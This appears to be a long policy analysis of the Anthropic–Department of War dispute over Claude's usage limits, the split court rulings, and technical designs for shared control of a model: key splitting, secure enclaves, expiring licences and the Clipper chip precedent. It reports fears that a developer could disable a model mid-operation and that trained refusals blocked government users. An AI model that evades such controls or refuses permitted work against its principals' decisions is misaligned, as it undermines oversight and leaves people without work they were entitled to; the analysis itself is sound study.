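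| Usage terms | Bans on two uses, with no technical means of enforcement | All lawful purposes, with limits on three uses | All lawful purposes, with limits that critics call symbolic | Reportedly all lawful purposes for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia |
| Cleared staff | No reported role in operations | Engineers placed with military units; safety researchers "in the loop" | Not public | Not public |
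| Power over a single use | None | Possibly a refusal or a flag from a filter; no published right of approval | None; the contract reportedly rules out a veto | None known, apart from any power to switch off hosting |

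## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

No published contract lets a developer approve or refuse individual military uses of its model, but Anthropic may have proposed such a term in December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, described the proposal in a court declaration of 24 March 2026. He said that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Under that arrangement, either use would have required the consent of both the department and the company.

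### The offer of a telephone call

Michael described the offer almost four months after the meeting, while the department was defending itself in court. In a memorandum of 2 March, he had made the stronger claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly in February that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

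Michael's account and the court's finding can both be right. Letting a client phone the developer for an exception gives the client more freedom if the contract bans the use, but it gives the developer a veto if the client expects to use the model for anything lawful. Anthropic started from a policy that the department's suppliers had already accepted, while the department started from the all-lawful-uses term that it wanted in every contract.

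Calling Anthropic for approval would suit its red line on surveillance much better than its red line on autonomous weapons. Armed forces want autonomous weapons largely because people react too slowly, for example against a swarm of incoming drones, so nobody could call the company before each shot. Anthropic could at most approve a type of weapon or a mission beforehand. Searches of Americans' records can more often wait for an answer.

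In the passage the court quotes, Michael does not say who would have answered the phone, how quickly, or what would have happened if nobody did. The department would also have had to decide for itself when to call, because Anthropic could not see its prompts.

### Two red lines and a deadline

The negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and to let contractors and subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes too. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael discussed the remaining restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract language.

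Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could have grave consequences. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance laws. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not on second-guessing the military.

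But the company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei argued publicly that some uses of AI could undermine democracy. Better test results could settle a disagreement about reliability but not one about values, so the department had some reason to doubt that a more capable Claude would end the dispute.

An Anthropic executive asked a software supplier a question, apparently about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and officials held the question against the company. The supplier was Palantir, according to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeals ruling at length. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether the company would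 make its software stop working.

The government's files do not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation. A developer with a real right of approval would have to ask such questions routinely. An agreed channel for them might have prevented the suspicion, since officials would have expected them.

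Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with any federal agency. Alternatively, the department might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private production for national defence.

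Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. But a government can consistently believe that a product is valuable and its maker unreliable. Both threats put the same kind of pressure on Anthropic, because either would leave it worse off than losing the contract. Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. On 26 February he publicly refused its demand.

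### The orders of 27 February

President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. In a social media post, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He also declared that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and called the decision final.

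Some agencies acted the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury dropped it within a week. The agency that looks after American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's models.

The department wrote its formal justification after these announcements. Lin found that Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March was the only analysis behind the designation. Michael argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for an approval role, criticised the department in the press and questioned an operation. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day.

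On the morning of 4 March, Michael also sent Amodei what appears to have been updated contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Lin concluded that officials had been privately pursuing a deal while publicly seeking to punish Anthropic. But Michael may have hoped that an agreement would make the designation unnecessary. Even if he and Amodei had agreed on every clause, Hegseth would still have had to reverse an order he had called final. A developer negotiating over shared consent needs to know whether the official it is negotiating with can commit their superiors.

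### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the department had relied on two procurement laws that different courts review. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Lin's court could hear the challenge to the designation under the other law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and to the orders of 27 February.

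Lin suspended the orders and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, its judges considered the financial risk to one company "relatively contained" and did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. The final rulings were split in the same way.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
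|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Government actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
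| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Court's view of the procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | The court set aside the designation and blocked the wider bans | The exclusion stands |

The rulings differ in large part because the two laws are worded differently. Congress wrote § 3252 after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. The department's own instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements", and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about § 3252, as Bot Mutiny reports, but held that the 2018 law covers more.

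The courts also disagreed about why the department had acted. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model. Lin took this as a concession that the company would have been punished even if it had accepted the department's terms, so its refusal alone could not explain the punishment. She relied heavily on the two social media posts and on Michael's complaint that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit drew largely on the same memorandum but held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

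The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had to explain why the government had banned Claude from civilian agencies and cut Anthropic off from military contractors altogether, which a dispute over a military contract does not explain well. The D.C. Circuit only had to explain why the department had removed Claude from its own supply chain.

Both laws require the department to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no evidence of which alternatives officials had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. That reasoning is practical, but it makes the requirement easy to meet, since a complete ban will nearly always be quicker than a partial one.

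Lin thought a hearing beforehand would have mattered because the department misunderstood the technology. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. At a hearing, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. Government lawyers later dropped Michael's claim. The D.C. Circuit considered any procedural error harmless because the department gave Anthropic a chance to respond afterward. It sent the company its supporting papers on 19 March, received a response and declined on 3 June to reconsider. But by June the department had been preparing to remove Claude for three months, which gave it much less reason to change its mind.

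### Retraining as continuing control

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, replied that the company did not need one, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The department has to keep accepting new versions, they wrote, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

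According to the majority's opinion, Anthropic blocks certain tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", under which it should balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and respect privacy and political freedom. The judges noted that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

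The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product's design to "deny" its function. The legal argument is that training a model to refuse a task denies a function. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority is right that retraining gives a developer lasting influence. But its interpretation of the law is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The department could presumably have excluded OpenAI on the same reasoning. The interpretation might even cover a lock that required a developer's approval, since such a lock exists to deny a function. Calling the lock manipulation would be odd if the department had agreed to it, but a later secretary might not feel bound by that agreement.

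Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, her dissent argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it should cover only similarly subversive and deceptive acts. She argued that Congress did not intend the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Clearinghouse's summary describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this must be a mistake, because that argument would have been a reason to join the majority.

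Congress's wording supports arguments on both sides. In the later law, Congress used "any person" instead of § 3252's "an adversary", and "manipulate" instead of "subvert", which suggests that it wanted a broader power. But it kept "sabotage" and "maliciously", which would be strange choices if an openly stated product limit were enough to trigger that power. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

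### The appeals

Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are thin evidence for a forecast, and full appeals courts rehear very few panel decisions.

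The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Wired expects years of appeals over both rulings, according to Bot Mutiny. For now, the Department of War can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on those systems, but it cannot stop contractors from using Claude for anything else.

Neither ruling decides whether a developer should have a say over surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin wrote in March that such questions were "not for this Court to answer" in this case, according to the Cato Institute, which thinks Congress should answer them.

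### Each side's best case

The government has a good argument that does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. A commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work in every lawful mission, and cannot know this if the supplier bans some lawful uses and the limits of the ban are unclear, even if the supplier is honest and never interferes. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

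The uncertainty extends to the model itself, because nobody can fully predict what a trained model will do. At the May hearing, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They warned in their opinion of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even an early Lawfare analysis that considered the designation unlawful accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about the vendor's reliability.

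The department also had a reason to do more than let its own contract end, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, and those products would have stayed in use.

However, the remedy Hegseth demanded does not fit this risk very well. If Anthropic had signed the all-lawful-uses term on 27 February, the version of Claude already in the department's systems would have behaved exactly as before, including refusing what it was trained to refuse. To remove those refusals, the department would have needed a right to specify or test how Anthropic trained the next version. The contract term would have settled who decides which uses to allow, which a government can legitimately want, but it would not have made the model more predictable.

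Anthropic's best argument is that it was open about its limits. The department had worked with the company under these restrictions for about two years, and government customers had praised Claude. Anthropic announced what its product would not do and then offered to help replace it, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. A supplier that explains where its model is unreliable is also more useful to a commander than one that agrees to any terms.

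Anthropic still had no right to the contract, and Lin stressed that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. The company would have had a weak case if it had objected only to losing the work, but it had a much stronger one against the orders that went further, such as the ban on using Claude at agencies with no military role.

### What a refusal cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, and that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. It had an incentive to make the harm look large in court. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the orders.

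A developer considering a refusal has to account for such a penalty even if it is unlikely. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, which equals the maximum value of Anthropic's 2025 contract with the department. A developer's veto is not very credible if using it would cost more than the contract is worth. Lin's ruling reduced the potential penalty by blocking the broadest orders, but the D.C. Circuit left the department able to exclude a developer from military work without proving any bad motive.

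Henderson expected this to affect whichever company replaced Anthropic, which would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI and others accepted the all-lawful-uses term, although they may have done so for commercial reasons and not out of fear. Anthropic refused after hearing the threat, so such a penalty does not deter every company.

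The department feared abuse by the developer too, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own publicity. Nobody has produced evidence that the company asked for money or favours in return for an exception, or that it tried to block a particular operation. But it argued its case in an essay, an interview and a public statement during the talks, which put pressure on the department. Officials also commented in public, which annoyed Amodei. A shared-consent agreement could reasonably require both sides to keep quiet about a pending request, as long as it left them free to argue about the policy.

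The government was soon dealing with Anthropic again. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use Mythos, its new model, for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. The episode also suggests that a developer can regain bargaining power with a model that the government badly wants, although the talks are not known to have restored the two red lines in the Department of War's contracts.

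## Technical means of enforcing two keys on an AI model

If a developer wants more protection than Anthropic got from its contractual red lines, it needs a lock that keeps working on a machine the government owns, as the permissive action link did on nuclear weapons held by allies. Engineers would have to encrypt the model weights, split the decryption key between the two parties, and provide a place to use the key where neither party can keep a copy. Prototypes of these parts exist, but researchers have mostly built them to test models, not to control how a government uses them.

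### Splitting a decryption key

An encrypted model is useless without its decryption key, which is a very large number. Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, turns that number into several shares. Any group with a chosen number of shares can recover the key, but a group with fewer learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7. Someone picks a line with a random slope that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1 the line gives 10. At x = 2 it gives 13, which leaves 2, and at x = 3 it gives 16, which leaves 5. The three shares are (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

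Two points determine a line, so any two shareholders can recover the secret. From (1, 10) to (2, 2) the value changes by −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Someone who has only (1, 10) learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one line through that point. Real keys have dozens of digits, which makes guessing hopeless.

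A developer and an agency could use a two-of-two scheme, in which both must contribute their key shares, so either can block. In a two-of-three scheme, a third party also holds a share and can break a deadlock. This scheme does not require shared consent in the strict sense, because the agency and the third party can go ahead over the developer's refusal.

Adding a third share changes the error rates considerably. If all three shareholders judge independently at the error rates used in the earlier calculations, two-of-three approves 2.8 percent of improper requests, compared with 1 percent for two-of-two, but blocks only 0.7 percent of proper requests, compared with nearly 10 percent. The third shareholder needs to review a request only when the other two disagree, which would happen about one time in ten.

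A two-of-two scheme also fails if either party loses its share. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed the shares of all three election trustees to count its votes, and one trustee lost his. The association had to void the election and run it again with a two-of-three scheme (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Requiring all three shares was supposed to prevent any two trustees from colluding, so the change gave up some of that protection. A developer and an agency could keep backup copies of their shares instead, but they would have to guard each copy.

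### Using the key where neither side can copy it

Secret sharing protects a decryption key only until somebody combines the shares. If the agency did this on an ordinary computer, it would have the whole key and the decrypted model, and would never need to ask the developer again. The shares therefore have to be combined somewhere the computer's owner cannot inspect.

Some processors can create a protected area called a secure enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and that the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so whoever runs the computer sees only scrambled data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes enclaves as a way to protect model weights even from attackers who have broken into the servers.

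Each side also needs to know what is running in the enclave before it hands over its share, and it can check this through remote attestation. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software, and then signs the list of fingerprints. The list can cover the filters and approval rules as well as the model. The developer and the agency each compare the list with the fingerprints of the version they agreed to. To know what the software does, and not only that it is unchanged, they must also be able to inspect it and rebuild it to get the same fingerprints.

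A lock for the agency's model could combine these parts as follows:

1. The developer delivers encrypted weights, and the agency installs them on its own machine.
2. The machine starts an enclave and sends both parties a signed report on the software it has loaded.
3. Each party checks the report and sends its share over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave combines the shares, decrypts the weights and answers requests that meet the agreed rules.
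5. When the enclave shuts down, it erases the decrypted model and the key.

This gives both parties a say when the model starts. If they also wanted a say over every search, the enclave's rules could require both of them to digitally sign every request.

### What the pilots have shown

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested joint approval in an enclave. Normally the developer would want to hide its model from the institute, and the institute would want to hide its test questions from the developer. In the pilot, the old public model GPT-2 stood in for the developer's model and five rows of a public biology dataset for the test questions. A researcher wrote the test program, both organisations reviewed and approved it, and the enclave ran it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that this took 28 minutes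 and 3 seconds. Moving the data and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The whole process would fit within the two hours of the night-time search, but everyone in the pilot was already on the same call.

By November 2026 a similar system had run a commercial model. AVERI, an organisation that checks AI systems, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. The enclave ran code only after both parties had approved it, and kept the prompts hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI.

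The 2026 pilot left AVERI trusting Google more than the design intended. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. Google also ran the cloud and the service that verified the attestation. An agency and a developer would each be unlikely to accept a lock verified by the other. The pilot's model also fit on one graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many.

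The US government is interested in the technology. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. The agreement covers evaluating models but not locking the government's own models.

Speed is no longer a serious objection to confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, answering requests was about 1 to 3 percent slower and training was 10 to 13 percent slower. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent of its speed, mainly because it sent instructions to the graphics processor one at a time instead of in bundles, and each took about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing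 company and did not test whether the protection can be broken. The system they tested encrypted data passing between graphics processors. Nvidia's earlier systems left that data unencrypted to save time, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

A lock could also be built into the hardware and check every job. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate built between a small processor and the circuit that does a language model's arithmetic. A separate authority seals each approved job with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, marks its approval as used and only then starts the circuit, so an agency could not reuse an earlier approval for a new search. In tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that were altered or repeated, and it added about 10 microseconds to each job.

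Each of these jobs, however, was one matrix multiplication, and a single pass through the small model needed 210 of them. No duty officer could judge requests for individual multiplications, so software would have to turn one human approval of a search into thousands of approvals for the multiplications involved. The gate also works only if someone trustworthy controls its key and its reset. On the agency's own machine, a government employee would normally control both.

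### Licences that run out

A developer may want to withdraw consent after a model has started running. It cannot rely on sending a stop signal, because the machine's owner can block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. The developer can then stop the model by not renewing the permission.

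In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) designed a chip that stops working unless its licence is renewed. It contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some function the chip needs. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip. They return a signed licence for that number, which gives the block an allowance of operations. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. A licence is valid for only one random number, so nobody can reuse it. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of a current AI chip. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, which would make renewal depend on their joint consent.

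Nobody has built this chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop a way of counting operations on the chip, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely. A weaker version might arrive sooner, because operating licences could be added to current chips by updating their firmware, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

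A chip licence also suits a developer poorly. The developer does not make the chip, and a lapsed licence would shut down everything on it, including other companies' models. A licence inside the enclave could cover one model, or one restricted capability of that model. It would need either a clock that the owner cannot change or a count of the work done.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, recommend that people periodically make the slow decision whether to renew a licence, while the machine enforces it quickly and locally, without contacting anyone. They point out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the real governing authority. If only the developer held that key, it could threaten to withhold each renewal to extract concessions.

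### When communications fail

The designs differ most in what happens when the agency cannot reach the developer.

| Design | What happens when communications fail | Cost of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties sign every request | Restricted uses stop at once | Any outage blocks proper requests |
| Both parties send shares when the model starts | The model runs until it shuts down, then cannot restart | The developer cannot withdraw consent while it runs |
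| Two-of-three shares | The model starts if the agency can reach the third party | The other two can overrule the developer |
| Licence lasting several days | The model runs until the licence expires | The agency can keep going for days after the developer objects |
| Filters and logs with no lock | The model keeps running | The developer learns of a misuse later, if at all |

If the agency cannot reach the developer one time in ten, adding a third holder of a key share who is equally hard to reach cuts failed starts to one in a hundred, provided their outages are unrelated. The third share would not help if the agency's own connection failed.

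Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the two sides have time to restore contact, by satellite or even by carrying a storage device to the machine. But a longer licence gives the developer less control. With a seven-day licence, a developer that decides to stop a use waits three and a half days on average. That delay would be reasonable for ending a surveillance programme but too long to stop a two-hour search.

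Armed forces have reason to reject most of these designs for combat, because enemies jam radio links, cut cables and attack power supplies. Petrie's chip starts with an allowance of zero each time it powers on, so a field headquarters that lost both its generator and its satellite link would lose the model too, even if its last licence had days to run. The developer's licence server would also become a target, and an enemy could disable military systems by attacking a civilian company. General Lemnitzer had the same worry about the headquarters that held the codes for nuclear weapons, although those belonged to the armed forces.

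This objection is much weaker for searches of citizens' records. Analysts normally run them from offices with several reliable connections, and many searches can wait for a repair. The parties could lock only the search capability and leave the model's other functions running during an outage. A military client would still have to trust that a fault in the lock could not spread to the functions it needs in combat.

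### What a lock cannot check

Even if all of this works perfectly on the night of the search, the enclave can show only that the agency and the developer both approved, which version of the model ran, and which filters were on. Attestation "delivers facts, not semantics", as Chandra and colleagues put it, so the enclave cannot show whether the man is planning an attack or writing an article about the agency. The search of his contacts would look the same in either case. The agency could state its purpose on a form, but the enclave would confirm only that somebody had filled it in.

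Telling a lawful search from an abusive one is harder than the task arms inspectors have had, because the two differ in the official's reasons, which no instrument can measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles with an identical first stage, only one of which a treaty banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

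Filters can catch some misuse from the wording of a request. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves that a particular filter checked an answer. The system detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the proof or the answer, and it made responses 34 percent slower on average. But one of the filters tested, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 54 percent of unsafe content, along with about 11 percent of safe content.

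If a filter made mistakes at those rates on 10,000 requests, 100 of them improper, it would flag 54 improper requests and 1,089 proper ones. Fewer than one in twenty flagged requests would be improper. Llama Guard is a small general-purpose filter, and one trained on surveillance requests might do far better, but even that filter could not detect a false cover story that matched the wording of an honest request.

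Logs let an inspector compare the stated reason for a search with what happened next. If an analyst said that a man was about to carry out an attack, and the agency then took no further interest in him, the inspector would have reason to ask why. Enclave software can make such logs hard to alter secretly. But a log detailed enough to reveal a false purpose also reveals the agency's targets, so the agency will not want the developer to read it. The parties could encrypt the log and split its key as well, so that no one could read it alone. This would keep the targets secret, but it would also let the agency block an investigation of itself unless a third party held a share of the key and could help open the log.

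In the enclave pilots, both parties approved a program without seeing all the data it would process. A developer could also narrow the problem this way, by approving a search program that starts from one telephone number, follows at most two links and returns at most fifty names. The duty officer would not need to know whose number it was. An official could still use the program to look up a journalist, but not to list everyone who attended a protest. The program could also check for a judge's digital signature before it starts, much as a telephone carrier's employee checks for a court order.

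### When one party is the state

A company that rents an enclave usually assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not conspire against it. Trask and colleagues state this assumption in the Gemini study. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation moves trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier instead of removing the need for it. Assuming no conspiracy is reasonable between two businesses, but much less safe when one party is a government that owns the machine and has legal power over the manufacturer.

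*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but the paper rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second person checked seven of them. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that a lock could resist its own government indefinitely. A lock can make an override slow, expensive and hard to hide from the technicians involved. That would be enough to stop an official acting alone, but probably not a ministry determined to break it.

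### The Clipper chip

The United States government tried to split a key between two holders with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed and the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let investigators decode them during a lawful wiretap. Each chip had its own 80-bit key in two parts, and neither part alone helped decode a call. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), one part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury.

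The two holders had little to decide. An agency had to certify in writing that its wiretap was lawful, and an attorney involved in the investigation had to give the same assurance. If the request was in order, both holders sent their parts of the key. Like the telephone carriers after 2001, they relied on a statement from the side that wanted access.

Many people distrusted the plan before they knew who the holders would be. NIST (1994), in its notice adopting the standard, recorded complaints from 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal bodies that the government had not announced the details of the system. The encryption method was also secret, so outside researchers could not review it freely. One of them, Matt Blaze, still found a flaw in 1994 that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

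The government also promised an expiry mechanism before it was ready. The Justice Department said in February 1994 that the decoding device would stop being able to decode a chip's calls when the wiretap authorisation ended. In June, NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) acknowledged that someone had to turn off this ability by hand on the prototype, and that automatic expiry would come later. A developer should therefore test licence expiry on the delivered machine before relying on it. NIST also put the cost of the key-holding facilities at $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, which suggests that guarding shares properly is expensive even when the mathematics is simple.

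Clipper was voluntary, few people outside government adopted it, and it was defunct by 1996. The key was split so that a thief who stole one part could not work out the other, but both holders worked for the president. By June 1994 officials were looking for alternative holders outside the Cabinet departments. An AI model whose two shares belonged to the Department of War and the Department of Justice would have the same defect, because the president could order both departments to release them.

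## Who should hold the second key

The developer is the obvious candidate to hold a second key outside the executive, since it trains the model and sometimes hosts it. But many people who followed Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War think no company should have this power, and they disagree with one another about who should.

### The main candidates

Emil Michael and Amy Zegart think the elected government alone should decide on lawful military uses of AI. Lawfare quotes Michael's refusal to let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not a company's chief executive. In her essay for Langlotz and colleagues, Zegart adds that rigid rules about human approval could put the United States at a disadvantage even in defensive tasks, such as intercepting a nuclear missile. The argument from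 elections is weakest for secret uses, because voters can't punish officials for uses they never hear about.

Dario Amodei argues that a developer may refuse uses its model cannot perform safely. An engineer who refuses to certify a bridge for tanks is not making defence policy, and a developer could say the same about refusing to supply an unreliable model. The researcher Missy Cummings, a former adviser to Palantir, says that people must "babysit" these systems and verify their work, according to Newswav's *Anthropic’s stance against military use of AI underscores growing skepticism*. She also partly blames Anthropic for the hype about what AI can do. A developer normally gains by overstating its model's abilities, so its admission that the model isn't ready deserves some weight. But the reliability argument applies much better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance, because a model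 might search millions of records accurately, and the developer would then need another reason to refuse.

Others want legislatures to write the limits so that neither side can bargain over them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects to setting the rules for military AI through ad hoc haggling. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, also wants Congress involved, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) reports Alan Raul's call for a national policy on transformative AI. Michael also treats Congress as the source of the rules. But someone still has to apply a statute, sometimes at short notice, and if it bans "mass surveillance" without naming who decides what counts, the agency will decide.

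An independent body could hold the second key. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that has the authority to stop an AI system and is neither paid nor managed by the organisation it supervises. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) would give a veto to committees on which civil rights advocates and people from surveilled communities have as much power as technical experts. The veto would apply only above agreed thresholds, with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. The paper's mathematical model shows much less harm with a veto than without one, but it assumes that everyone obeys the veto, which is the main thing in doubt when the client is a government. Such a committee would also struggle to meet within two hours, and its members might not get security clearances. It could more easily approve categories of use in advance.

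### Refusing a sale, setting terms and stopping an operation

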